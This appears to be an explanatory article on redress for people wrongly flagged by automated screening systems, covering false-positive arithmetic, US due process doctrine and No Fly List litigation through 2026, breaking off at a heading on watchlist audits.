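# Redress and contestability for people misclassified by consequential AI systems

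## Wrong classifications and what due process asks

Governments and companies use automated systems to sort people into categories, such as travelers who may not board, benefit claimants who look like fraudsters, and people whose faces match a photograph from a crime scene. Misclassification means putting a person in a category they do not belong to. Some of these systems learn their rules from data. Others, including several of the oldest, compare names against a list that officials compiled or apply rules that a programmer wrote. In all of them, a misclassification can lead to an adverse decision, one that takes away or refuses something of value, such as a flight, a benefit or liberty.

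Redress is the process of finding a wrong classification, correcting it and repairing the harm. In the United States, due process law largely determines what a public body owes the people it has misjudged. Courts developed this law in disputes over welfare, jobs and driver's licenses. The number of people who need redress depends on the arithmetic of screening.

### Scores, thresholds and rare targets

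A classifier usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person is flagged. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, use the example of a school that wants to catch cheats. The school cannot observe cheating directly, so it uses a model to estimate the probability that each student cheated from features, which are measured facts such as the student's answers. It then accuses everyone whose estimate lies above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives, people wrongly flagged, but fewer false negatives, people wrongly missed. Better modeling does not remove this choice. If the true probability of cheating for a group of students is 95%, one in twenty of them is honest, and a threshold of 90% will lead the school to accuse the honest students too.

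When the targets of a search are rare, false positives far outnumber true positives. Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are targets. If it detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 99 targets and about 1,000 other people.

| | Real targets | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1,099 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,900 | about 998,901 |
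| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

About 91% of the flags are wrong, yet the system's maker could truthfully advertise that it classifies 99.9% of people correctly. A system that flagged nobody would classify 99.99% correctly. Raising detection to 100% would add one correct flag and leave the thousand wrong ones. To make even half the flags correct, the designer would have to cut the false positive rate tenfold, to about 0.01%, or use the system on a population in which targets are ten times as common.

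Medicine has the same problem, with less extreme numbers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. People estimate this figure badly, including physicians, who often give the test's detection rate instead. An official who hears a flagged person's complaint may well make the same mistake and start out believing that the system is nearly always right.

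The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) identifies three quantities that determine the number of errors in security screening: the accuracy of the test, the threshold, and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among the people tested. An appendix to the report concludes that where major security risks make up 1 in 1,000 employees or fewer, the polygraph would flag at least hundreds of innocent people for each spy it caught, even on optimistic assumptions about the test. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) applies the point to software that screens travelers, and says that even extremely accurate systems are guaranteed to produce a high number of false positives. This is true for any realistic false positive rate if enough people are screened.

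According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on flags for rare violence, the major validation studies of pretrial risk scores rarely report what share of "high-risk" flags are correct at the threshold in use. A flagged person needs that figure, but the studies typically report how well a score ranks people instead.

The worked example describes a system that scores everybody. When officials fill a list by nomination, they start from people whom someone already suspected, so the share of wrong entries could be much lower. It could also be high if the suspicions were poorly founded. Someone has to check the entries to find out, because the share cannot be worked out by arithmetic.

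### Five ways to be flagged wrongly

A wrong flag can come about in at least five ways, and a remedy that cures one may be useless for another.

The simplest wrong classification is mistaken identity, in which an accurate record is matched to the wrong person. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*, last updated in 2016, mentions reports of travelers who could not board because their names resembled a name on the list. Correcting the listed person's file does not help these travelers. They need a lasting way to prove that they are someone else, or the same match will recur on their next trip.

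A false record is about the right person but contains something untrue, such as a debt she has already paid or an income a clerk mistyped. She has to see the entry before she can dispute it, and the correction has to reach every database that copied the original. Freiesleben and colleagues count an incorrect feature value as a ground for reversal if the correct value would have changed the decision, which excludes the many small errors that make no difference to the result.

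Appeals are a poor way to correct a record that was once true but is now outdated, because the person may not know that the old entry still exists. Expiry dates and a duty to re-check records are more effective.

A classification can also be wrong because someone drew a wrong inference from true facts. In late 1972, two Kentucky police chiefs sent about 800 merchants a flyer of mug shots headed "Active Shoplifters", which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Paul v. Davis* (1976). One photograph showed Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer whom police had arrested for shoplifting in June 1971. He had pleaded not guilty, and no court had decided the charge, but the chiefs inferred from the arrest that he was an active shoplifter. A judge dismissed the charge shortly after the flyer went out, so the flyer was soon out of date as well. The arrest record was accurate, so correcting it would not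 have helped Davis. He needed a chance to add what it left out before the chiefs drew their conclusion.

The last kind is a bad rule correctly applied. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) builds a toy example from census records of 30,162 people. Its screening rule flags anyone who matches enough of 15 ordinary attributes, such as self-employment, a capital loss and a working week of more than 50 hours. The data contain no real targets, so every flag is a false alarm, even if every record is accurate and the rule runs exactly as written. A person who appeals against such a flag will lose if the reviewer only checks whether the rule was followed. Correcting the error means changing the rule for everyone, and individual appeals are an awkward way to do that.

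### The parts of redress

Notice means telling a person that a decision was made about them, why it was made, and how to challenge it. An appeal puts the decision before someone with the power to reverse it. Correction changes the decision and the record behind it. Compensation makes up for what the person lost in the meantime. A program may offer only some of these, and those it does offer may then be less effective. An appeal is little use to someone who never learned of the decision, and a person who wins a reversal may be flagged again if the record is not corrected.

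Contestability is a person's practical ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it changed. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a better decision next time, whether or not the last one was right. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rejected loan. Advice to pay off outstanding debts and apply again is recourse, given on the assumption that the rejection was valid. But an applicant who would have repaid the loan wants evidence that the bank misjudged her. Researchers have studied recourse far more than contestability, and they disagree about what contesting a decision should involve. Recourse is nearly meaningless for a traveler whom a system mistakes for a terrorist, because the traveler has no conduct to improve.

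### When the Constitution requires a hearing

The US Constitution forbids government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The rule binds only public bodies, so a person challenging a private insurer or credit bureau has to rely on statutes and ordinary lawsuits. It also applies only where the government takes away a protected interest. Property includes driver's licenses and benefits granted by statute, as well as land and money.

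Harm to reputation alone does not trigger due process. Davis sued the police chiefs, arguing that the label would keep him out of shops and damage his prospects of work, but the Supreme Court held that he had lost neither liberty nor property. The Court had to distinguish *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which officials lost after they "posted" a woman as an excessive drinker without a hearing. It reasoned that posting had also made it illegal to sell her alcohol, which took away a right she had held under state law. A damaging label therefore triggers due process only when it comes with some change in legal status, a requirement lawyers call the stigma-plus rule. Davis could still sue for defamation in state court. Justice Brennan, dissenting, wrote that the ruling let police brand innocent people as criminals without a trial. Scholars criticized it too, and Mitnick, in the *UC Davis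 Law Review*, collects verdicts that include "wholly startling". The rule matters a good deal for automated systems because many produce only a label. A risk score that stops a benefit triggers due process, but one that only makes officials wary of someone may not. Several courts have held that due process applies to the No Fly List because it can impair the right to travel.

Once a protected interest is at stake, the government must normally give notice and a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court quoted from an earlier case in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Most of the argument is about what that requires in practice, above all whether the hearing must come before the loss or may follow it.

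In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court required a nearly full trial before a state could cut off welfare: adequate notice, a chance to confront witnesses and speak in person, a lawyer if the recipient wanted one, an impartial decision-maker, and a reasoned decision based only on the evidence at the hearing. Welfare recipients have little money, so a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it waited for the error to be corrected.

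George Eldridge drew disability benefits, which do not depend on need. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter, with reasons, that it believed his disability had ended. He wrote back to disagree. The agency stood by its view and his payments stopped. He could have had a hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but the process took more than a year. He argued that the hearing had to come first. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six votes to two, after weighing three factors:

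1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of any added safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would cost.

This weighing is the Mathews test. On the first factor, the Court thought a disabled worker was likely to suffer less than a welfare recipient. On the second, it stressed that disability decisions depend mostly on doctors' written reports, whereas welfare decisions often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Eldridge's representative could also read the whole file, and Eldridge could answer the agency's reasons before it acted. The second factor would weigh differently for an automated system that stopped payments without any of these steps. *Adaptable Due Process*, an article in the *University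 of Pennsylvania Law Review*, makes that argument about welfare, where automated eligibility decisions have become hard for recipients to challenge, and suggests that courts may need to weigh the factors again.

The distinction between paper and testimony also applies to people who are wrongly flagged. Someone who shares a suspect's name can often prove the mistake with a document, but someone whom an agency suspects of bad intentions based on true facts may need to be heard in person.

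### The test as a comparison of costs

The Seventh Circuit's *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (1982), a decision of the federal appeals court based in Chicago, read the three factors as a cost-benefit test. Judge Richard Posner multiplied the value of the interest by the probability that, without the safeguard, an error would destroy it, and set the product against the safeguard's cost. Put as a rule, extra procedure is due when

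errors prevented × harm of each error > burden of the procedure.

The case concerned towing illegally parked cars. The owner loses the use of the car for a few hours, officers seldom misjudge whether a car is illegally parked, and requiring them to warn the owner first would end towing because the owner would drive off. So a prompt hearing afterwards was enough. Posner conceded that actual figures would rarely be available.

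Fifteen years later, Posner supplied figures in the Seventh Circuit's *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), where drivers wanted the officer who wrote a parking ticket to attend the hearing. He took an average fine of $55 and assumed that the officer's presence would cut the chance of a wrong finding from 5% to 2.5%, which would save an innocent driver $1.38. He compared that saving with an estimated 134,000 police hours a year. This sets one driver's benefit against police time for the whole city, but a citywide comparison still goes against the drivers. Over the 67,000 hearings that officers would attend, the saving is about $92,000, or roughly 69 cents for each police hour.

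The Seventh Circuit also considered the cost to drivers. It called a further appeal to the county court an "illusory" remedy because filing one cost $200, twice the largest possible fine.

The calculation is very different for rare-target screening. If each of the 1,099 flagged people in the worked example gets a review, and the reviews clear half of the 1,000 who are innocent, each review has about a 45% chance of undoing an error, compared with 2.5% in the parking case. The harm may also be a lost job or a night in a cell instead of $55, and the number of reviews is small relative to the million people screened. The risk is that a review also clears some of the 99 real targets, or shows them how the system found them. If the target is dangerous enough, a government will argue that even one such release outweighs hundreds of corrections, and the only way to address that argument within the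 formula is to estimate the harm.

Estimates of error and of harm are both easy to get wrong. In the Eldridge case, the parties disagreed about how often the agency erred. Of the decisions that claimants appealed after a first reconsideration, 58.6% were reversed. Reversals were 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% excluding those made at the quick reconsideration stage. None of these figures includes wrong denials that nobody appealed. The majority considered harm to the typical recipient, on the principle that procedure follows "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Brennan's dissent described what happened to Eldridge himself, and back pay would have undone little of the harm. After the benefits stopped, the lender foreclosed on the family's home, their furniture was repossessed, and parents and children slept in one bed.

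### What the sum leaves out

The main objection to the test is that it considers only accuracy and expense. Mashaw made this objection in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, published the year of the decision, arguing that the Court had focused on technique and neglected the values that due process exists to protect. The Court itself has sometimes recognized more than one such value. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), it named two central concerns: preventing mistaken deprivations and letting the people affected take part in the decision.

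Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, tests the second concern by imagining a criminal court that meets in secret, excludes the defendant and the defense lawyer, and never makes a mistake. He calls it Star Chamber, after the old English court. A hearing could not improve its verdicts, so on the cost reading it would be a waste. Many people nonetheless feel that the convicted defendant has been wronged, and Solum thinks the feeling survives reflection. His explanation is that a decision has legitimate authority over a person only if that person had the right to observe, present evidence and argument, and learn the reasons.

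A defender of the sum can reply that participation is valuable because it usually improves accuracy, or because people like to be heard, and that both can go into the calculation. Solum agrees that the value of participation depends on its possible effect on results, since a right to speak that could never affect the outcome would be worthless. But he denies that its value reduces to that effect or to the satisfaction people get from it. He also concedes that no system can provide participation whatever the expense.

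The two views disagree less often than their philosophical differences suggest. When nine flags in ten are wrong, accuracy alone is a strong reason to hear the people flagged. The views diverge when a system becomes very accurate, because each gain in accuracy weakens the case for a hearing under the cost reading but not under Solum's. However, his theory concerns final, binding judgments in civil courts, and he acknowledges that the balancing approach predominates in disputes over administrative action.

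## The No Fly List in court

The No Fly List names people whom the US government bars from commercial flights to, from, within or over the United States. Officials choose the names without using a machine-learning model. Federal agencies nominate people, the FBI-run Threat Screening Center decides whom to accept, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) enforces the list at airports. Travelers have been suing over the list since the mid-2000s, and most of the cases are mainly about what the government must tell people it bars from flying. Until 2015 the government told them nothing. It now tells citizens and permanent residents whether they are listed and, if they ask, usually gives some explanation. Courts have accepted this arrangement even when the explanation was one sentence long.

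### Who belongs on the list

The No Fly List is part of the terrorist watchlist, the central dataset of known and suspected terrorists, and a person has to qualify for both. For the watchlist, officials need a reasonable suspicion that someone is a known or suspected terrorist. They must be able to point to actual intelligence, since a hunch does not count. Judge Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out what the No Fly List adds. Officials must reasonably suspect that the person poses a threat of at least one of these:

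1. terrorism against an aircraft or civil aviation;
2. domestic terrorism against the US homeland;
3. international terrorism against a US government facility abroad or its staff;
4. any violent act of terrorism that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out.

This is a low bar, because officials can suspect that someone might be a threat while believing that he probably is not. According to *Anas Elhady v. Charles H. Kable* (2019), an Eastern District of Virginia trial court ruling on the wider watchlist, officials need no evidence that a person has committed a crime or will commit one, and they may list someone a jury has acquitted. They may consider travel, associates, money transfers and the study of Arabic. They may also consider religion and ethnicity, though not as the only ground. Many errors under this standard will be wrong inferences from true facts, and a listed person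 can seldom correct an inference without knowing what it was.

Before 2015, a traveler who could not board a flight could complain only to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). The program passed the complaint to the Threat Screening Center, which checked whether the person was listed and whether the listing was justified. DHS TRIP then told the traveler that the review was complete. It neither confirmed nor denied a listing, gave no reasons, and offered no assurance that the traveler could board the next flight.

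### An error that took a trial to find

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was one of the few people to learn why the government had listed her. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco's airport in January 2005 when she tried to board a flight. She sued in 2006, and *Ibrahim v. DHS* reached trial in December 2013 after two appeals to the Ninth Circuit. The evidence showed that an FBI agent had misread a nomination form in 2004 and ticked its boxes the wrong way round. He had not meant to put her on the No Fly List, and he discovered his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him under oath in 2013. Judge William Alsup ordered the government to trace the error through its databases and correct it. The case took eight years to reach judgment, and her lawyers put their fees and expenses at close to $4 million.

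The Eastern District of Virginia later quoted Alsup's view that "the Executive Branch must be free to maintain its watchlists in secret", just as it keeps organized crime investigations secret. Alsup granted Ibrahim a correction but left the general question of notice to other judges.

### *Latif* and the procedure of 2015

Ten people whom airlines had turned away brought that question to a federal court in Oregon in 2010. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Judge Anna Brown applied the Mathews test and ruled that the old letters violated due process.

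On the private interest, Brown described how the plaintiffs had lost jobs and years with their spouses and children, and had missed medical care, schooling, religious rites and funerals. In a passage that Fisher quotes, she wrote that international travel "is not a mere convenience or luxury in this modern world". She thought the risk of error was high because officials applied a low standard of proof to a file that contained only the government's evidence, and listed people could not usefully add to it without knowing what was in it. She accepted that the government had a compelling interest in preventing terrorism, but not that this justified telling listed people nothing. She ordered new procedures that would give the plaintiffs enough notice to submit relevant evidence. The government could choose between giving them unclassified summaries of its reasons and showing the classified reasons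 to a lawyer with a security clearance.

The government chose summaries, and since 2015 a citizen or permanent resident on the No Fly List has gone through three stages.

DHS TRIP first asks the Threat Screening Center whether the traveler is on the No Fly List, then writes to the traveler with the answer. About 98% of inquiries to the program end at this check because the person matches nobody on the watchlist. This check is the part of the process that helps travelers who merely share a listed person's name.

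A listed traveler may then ask for more information. DHS TRIP sends a second letter identifying which of the four criteria applies, usually with an unclassified summary of the supporting information. The government decides how much detail is safe to release, and it may release none. The traveler can reply in writing and attach evidence.

The Center reads the reply and can remove the person from the list at once. If it wants to keep the listing, it sends a recommendation to the TSA Administrator, who can keep the person on the list, remove them, or send the case back with questions. The Administrator's decision is a final order, which the traveler can challenge in a federal appeals court.

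The new procedure has led to some removals. The government told one man, Jamal Tarhuni, that it had concerns about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He answered with a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government took him off the list, citing his submissions among its reasons. He could answer the government's concerns because it had named a place and a period he could account for. The procedure does not cover foreigners such as Ibrahim, and it includes no hearing or decision-maker from outside the government.

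### What the Ninth Circuit required, and for whom

Four of the Oregon plaintiffs, all US citizens, stayed on the list after going through the new procedure and appealed in *Kashem v. Barr*. Three had received letters with fairly specific reasons. The government said, for example, that one had admitted to weapons training at a camp in Somalia. The fourth man's letter gave only the vague reason that officials were worried about why he had gone to Yemen in 2010. The plaintiffs asked for six further safeguards.

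| What the plaintiffs wanted | Fisher's answer |
|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence of a threat | Reasonable suspicion is enough |
| All the reasons for the listing | Yes, with an exception for classified reasons |
| The evidence itself | Yes for most unclassified evidence; the same exception for the rest |
| Any evidence in their favor | On the same terms as evidence against them |
| A live hearing with cross-examination | Not in this case, though perhaps in another |
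| Access for a lawyer with a security clearance | Sometimes appropriate, not required here |

The exception for classified material applies only if the material truly bears on national security and there is no workable substitute, such as a summary or disclosure to a cleared lawyer. Judges should make the government explain what it withheld, why, and why a less restrictive measure would not suffice. Although this rule is demanding as written, all four plaintiffs lost under it.

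The court admitted that neither side had a good precedent on the standard of proof. Reasonable suspicion normally justifies something brief, such as a police stop, whereas a No Fly listing has no end date. But cases requiring clear and convincing evidence involved heavier losses, such as deportation or commitment to a hospital. Fisher deferred to Congress, which had told TSA to stop people who "may be" a threat. The plaintiffs' two experts had said they knew of no method that reliably predicts terrorist activity. If they were right, a higher standard would have emptied much of the list, which may be why the court was reluctant to impose one.

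The court's handling of the evidence is harder to defend. The government had given the plaintiffs none of the original material, not even the unclassified part. Fisher held that any error was harmless because the judges, after reading the secret filings, doubted that the plaintiffs could have used the material to undermine their listings. But the judges had never heard the plaintiffs' rebuttal, so they were guessing what it would have been. They also ruled that the man who had gone to Yemen had fair notice that his conduct fell within the criteria, though he could not read their reasons.

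The four plaintiffs got no hearing, even though their listings depended partly on credibility, disputed facts and hearsay, which is when a hearing usually helps most. One plaintiff said his statements were coerced while he was detained in Kenya and Ethiopia. The court thought cross-examination might expose foreign sources or methods. None of the four had attached any evidence to his written reply, which supports the court's position.

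In *Julienne Busic v. TSA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit ruled against a woman who did not dispute the facts. Busic helped hijack an airliner in 1976, and a bomb her group left at Grand Central Station killed a police officer. She was paroled after 13 years and flew freely for about two decades, until an airline refused to carry her in January 2009. The government relied largely on her conviction, which was public. She argued that one old crime did not make her a present threat, but the judges disagreed. They also found the redress procedure adequate and held that she had no right to the unredacted record. They considered the issues too routine for a published opinion, but three years later the same court relied on the case in ruling against a man whose alleged conduct was almost entirely secret.

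### Travelers who can still board

Most people on the watchlist are not on the No Fly List. Some are on the Selectee List, which means extra screening before a flight, and DHS TRIP still sends them the old kind of letter.

Twenty-three US citizens who believed they were on the wider watchlist sued in the Eastern District of Virginia. The lead plaintiff, Anas Elhady, said that border officers had handcuffed him when he returned from a short trip to Canada and questioned him for hours in a cold room, and that he had needed emergency hospital treatment. Judge Anthony Trenga ruled for the plaintiffs in 2019. He called the watchlist's redress process a "black box" and found a substantial risk of error because no independent party reviewed listings. He also gave weight to how widely the FBI shares watchlist status. More than 18,000 police and other law enforcement agencies receive it, as do about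 533 private entities, including the security forces of hospitals and universities, so a traffic stop can become dangerous for a person wrongly listed.

The Fourth Circuit's *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV* (2021) reversed the lower court without deciding whether the procedure was fair. Judge Wilkinson found that no protected interest was involved, so the government owed the plaintiffs no process. He reasoned that most of the airport delays lasted an hour or less, that the plaintiffs could still reach their destinations, and that there is no right to convenient travel. He treated Elhady's detention as an outlier that could be challenged separately as an unreasonable seizure. The reputation claim failed under *Paul v. Davis*, the shoplifter flyer case, because the government had not published the label and no plaintiff had shown the loss of a legal right. Two other federal appeals courts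 had already ruled the same way. Under these rulings, a person whom the government labels a suspected terrorist but still allows to fly has no constitutional right to be told.

### Leaving the list in mid-lawsuit

The government can remove a plaintiff from the No Fly List and then argue that the court has nothing left to decide. It did this during a lawsuit by Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not end the case. The government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct he complained of, but its declaration covered only current information, so it might still relist him if he did the same things again.

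The ruling allowed Fikre's case to continue but did not entitle him to any reasons. It also has limits, since the D.C. Circuit held in *Moharam v. TSA* in 2025 that removing a person from the list can end a direct challenge to a TSA order.

Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran, was on the watchlist and had formerly been on the No Fly List, according to Judge Rushing (2025) in *Saadiq Long v. Pamela Bondi*. Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025) reports that the Fourth Circuit let him proceed in August 2025 because he said TSA had denied him credentials he needed to work as a truck driver. Losing a credential is a more concrete harm than an hour's delay, and a court could restore the credential. The court also revived his No Fly List claims, but it decided only that he may sue.

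Secrecy can make it hard to establish even standing to sue. In the Constitutional Law Center for Muslims in America's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), lawyers for the seven members of the Jibril family told the Supreme Court that lower courts had found the family lacked standing, and that the Jibrils still did not know the facts behind that finding.

### Khalid and the sealed record

On April 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit issued two rulings about Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent. FBI agents had questioned him in 2012, when he was 16 or 17, after a flight from Pakistan. In 2019, he could not board a flight to the United States. He applied to DHS TRIP, learned that he was on the No Fly List, and asked why.

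Judge Pillard (2026), in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, writes that DHS TRIP told him in January 2022 that he met the fourth criterion, meaning that he posed a threat of violent terrorism and was capable of carrying it out. The unclassified summary cited his "association with a known terrorist organization", a group the government did not name, and concerns about his candor in the 2012 interview about his contacts and activities in Pakistan from 2008 to 2012. He would have been 12 or 13 at the start of that period.

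Khalid's lawyer replied in March that Khalid had been a minor at the time of the interview and had answered truthfully as far as he remembered. The lawyer also said that Khalid had no association with foreign terrorists and neither the wish nor the capacity to harm the United States. These denials were general, but it was hard for him to be more specific when nobody had named the organization. In June the TSA Administrator kept him on the list, citing the "totality of available information", some of it withheld.

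TSA gave Khalid a redacted record and gave the judges the rest under seal. It described the withheld material as law enforcement information, sensitive security information, or classified information. Officials filed declarations explaining why the first two kinds had to stay secret, but they filed none about the classified material, and the judges satisfied themselves by reading it. Pillard acknowledged that courts need extraordinary circumstances to decide a case on evidence one side cannot see. In her court, these include a valid claim of privilege, a compelling security concern, and disclosure of as much as the government can release. She found that Khalid's case qualified. The opinion does not discuss whether a cleared lawyer could have read the file for Khalid, an alternative that the Ninth Circuit expects judges to consider.

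*Busic* had largely settled the due process question. The court had held there that the DHS TRIP procedure was adequate, given the weight of national security and the existence of other ways to travel. Khalid was free to enter the United States by means other than an airplane. That option is of little use to a man living in Pakistan, and the Ninth Circuit had recognized in *Kashem* that flying is often the only practical way to cover such distances. Khalid's claim about reputation failed because he had not argued that the label took away any legal right.

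Khalid also argued that the evidence was too weak. The court asked only whether a reasonable person could accept it as proof, and it deferred heavily to the agencies on security. He guessed that the case against him rested on statements by his estranged mother. The judges knew whether he was right but did not disclose it in their opinion. They found that the sealed record supported the order, and that TSA had relied on permissible factors, not on his being a young Muslim man with Pakistani roots.

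### The argument over secrecy

The government wants to protect both the fact of a listing and the reasons for it. It argues that disclosing the fact of a listing would let a terrorist group use DHS TRIP to find out which of its members were unknown to the authorities, and send those members through the airport. It also argues that a suspect who learned he was listed could destroy evidence or change his habits. The Fourth Circuit found these arguments persuasive.

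The argument for keeping a person's status secret is more persuasive for the wider watchlist than for the No Fly List. A person who cannot board a flight already has a strong clue that they are listed, and since 2015 the government has confirmed No Fly listings to citizens. Someone TSA pulls aside for extra screening does not have a strong clue, because TSA selects many travelers at random and most of those selected are not on the watchlist.

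The government's case for withholding reasons is stronger. Even a reason given without detail can reveal an informant, a foreign service that shared intelligence, or a recorded conversation, and no court can undo the disclosure. Classified and unclassified facts often appear in the same report. The possible harm from a wrong disclosure is also greater, since it might get people killed, while a wrong listing keeps one person from flying. The government can add that its decision is not final, because judges read the whole record it relied on. Fisher found its evidence about the dangers of disclosure persuasive.

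Listed travelers answer that nobody can rebut evidence they have not seen. The Supreme Court's decision in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) supports them. It describes as "relatively immutable" the principle that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it to be untrue. A judge reading alone can tell whether a file supports a listing. But without the traveler there to explain, she usually cannot tell whether a translator chose the wrong word, a witness had a grudge, or a suspicious payment was for a wedding.

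In the Ibrahim case, the nomination form looked like a decision to list her, and the mistake came out only because lawyers could question the agent who had filled it in. A summary telling her that an agent had nominated her would have been accurate but would not have revealed the mistake. One case cannot show how common such mistakes are, but closed review is poorly suited to finding them.

A security-cleared lawyer would meet part of each side's concern. The lawyer may be unable to discuss the file with the client, which limits the help, but as the Ninth Circuit has put it, "limited utility is very different from no utility". Some countries go further and appoint a special advocate to argue for the excluded person. Each additional reader could leak the file, which is a good reason to limit the number of lawyers but a weaker reason to allow none, since judges, clerks and government lawyers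 already handle the same papers.

### Two lists, two courts

Khalid could be on the No Fly List only if he was also on the terrorist watchlist, so he had challenged both listings. In the second ruling of April 14, *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche*, Judge Henderson (2026) held that no court could yet hear his challenge to the watchlist entry.

A federal statute, section 46110, gives appeals courts exclusive power to set aside TSA orders. The statute does not cover the Threat Screening Center, which belongs to the FBI, so a complaint about the watchlist normally starts in a district court. Khalid's injuries, including likely searches at land borders and a delay to his wife's visa, would ordinarily let him sue there. But if the district court took him off the watchlist, he would automatically come off the No Fly List too. That would nullify the TSA order keeping him on the list, which only an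 appeals court may set aside. Henderson concluded that the district court could not grant the remedy and had to dismiss the case. The appeals court could not hear the claim either, because it has no power over the Center.

Henderson called this "an ordering problem" because Khalid had to get off the No Fly List before he could challenge the watchlist entry. She considered review only temporarily unavailable, since he could apply to DHS TRIP again after his next difficulty at an airport or border.

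Pillard, who had written the opinion against Khalid in the first case, dissented in the second. She argued that the remedy he wanted would bind the Center, over which the district court clearly has power. The remedy might also make the TSA order pointless, but court rulings often have such side effects. For example, only the D.C. Circuit can review the conditions that the Federal Communications Commission puts on a merger, yet a district court can still decide that the merger itself breaks antitrust law. The Center can make a TSA order pointless at any time by removing someone from the watchlist, as it had done in *Moharam*, so a court should be able to order it to do the same. The two decisions depend on each other only because the government designed its procedure that way.

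Pillard also denied that the first ruling had already resolved the same issue. Henderson reasoned that TSA must have satisfied itself that Khalid belonged on the watchlist, since that is a requirement for the No Fly List. Pillard found nothing in the record to show that TSA checks this. TSA asks the Center and relies on its answer. TSA sees only a file assembled for the redress process, while the Center holds more evidence, some of which might undermine TSA's inferences. A district court could therefore find the watchlist entry unsupported without contradicting the earlier ruling. If the government thought a court had already decided some fact, it could invoke the ordinary rules against relitigation.

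This part of the dissent also shows a weakness in her own opinion that day. The court upheld TSA's order partly because TSA had reasonably trusted the Center, but it could review only the record that TSA had, and no judge has yet examined everything the Center knows about Khalid.

Her last point was that courts presume Congress wants agency actions to be open to review. Henderson had read a statute about which court should hear a case in a way that left no court able to hear it. Even the government had not asked for this, and had argued that the appeals court should hear both claims.

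Pillard thought Khalid could immediately bring a new suit against the Center over both lists, provided he did not apply to DHS TRIP again. The Center reviews every listed US citizen twice a year, and each new decision replaces the TSA order as the basis for the listing. Khalid's order dated from June 2022. Henderson mentioned this route too, but declined to rule on whether it would work. If Pillard is right, a listed citizen can do better in court by avoiding the official redress program, because using it produces a TSA order that blocks the larger claim. Papers, Please!'s *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026), a critical commentary from a travel-rights website, calls her route hypothetical and says the two rulings deny Khalid any meaningful review.

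The Seventh Circuit took up the same statute on August 4, 2026, in *Halil Demir v. Markwayne Mullin* (2026). Demir, a naturalized citizen, runs an international aid organization. The government has given him security clearances to attend some events, but TSA has subjected him to extra screening since 2016. He complained to DHS TRIP five times and received a letter that confirmed nothing. He believes he is on the Selectee List, partly because his name appeared in a copy that a hacker took from an airline. According to Bloomberg Law's *Terror Watchlist Case Belongs in District Court, Challenger Says* (2026), his lawyer told the judges that Demir did not know which agency had listed him or what information it had relied on.

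The court let him challenge his listings in a district court, since the Center alone controls the Selectee List and no TSA order stood in the way. But it held that his complaint about DHS TRIP itself, that it tells people too little, must start in an appeals court. The rulings of 2026 divide the claims like this:

| What the person challenges | Where the claim goes |
|---|---|
| A TSA order keeping them on the No Fly List | Appeals court |
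| A watchlist or Selectee entry, with no TSA order in force | District court |
| A watchlist entry while a TSA No Fly order is in force | Neither court, until the order falls or a new decision replaces it (D.C. Circuit) |
| The fairness of DHS TRIP as a program | Appeals court (Seventh Circuit) |

The Seventh Circuit admitted that sending one man's complaint to two courts was odd, and a separate opinion in the case urged the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents that led to this result. Appeals courts normally work from a record that someone else has compiled, while a district court can take testimony and order the parties to produce more evidence. Judges applying the Mathews test to DHS TRIP will need to know how the program handles a complaint and what the government would lose by explaining more, but Demir's file may contain little beyond the letters he received.

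## What audits of the terrorist watchlist found

A few government bodies can read the files that Khalid, Busic and the Oregon plaintiffs had to argue about without seeing. The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, published a series of watchlist audits between 2005 and 2014. Two more reports came out in 2025, one from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, and one from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

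Many of the problems the audits found were clerical, arising from paperwork and name matching rather than machine learning. Agencies held conflicting records about the same person, and people stayed on the list long after the FBI had closed its investigation of them.

### Records that disagreed

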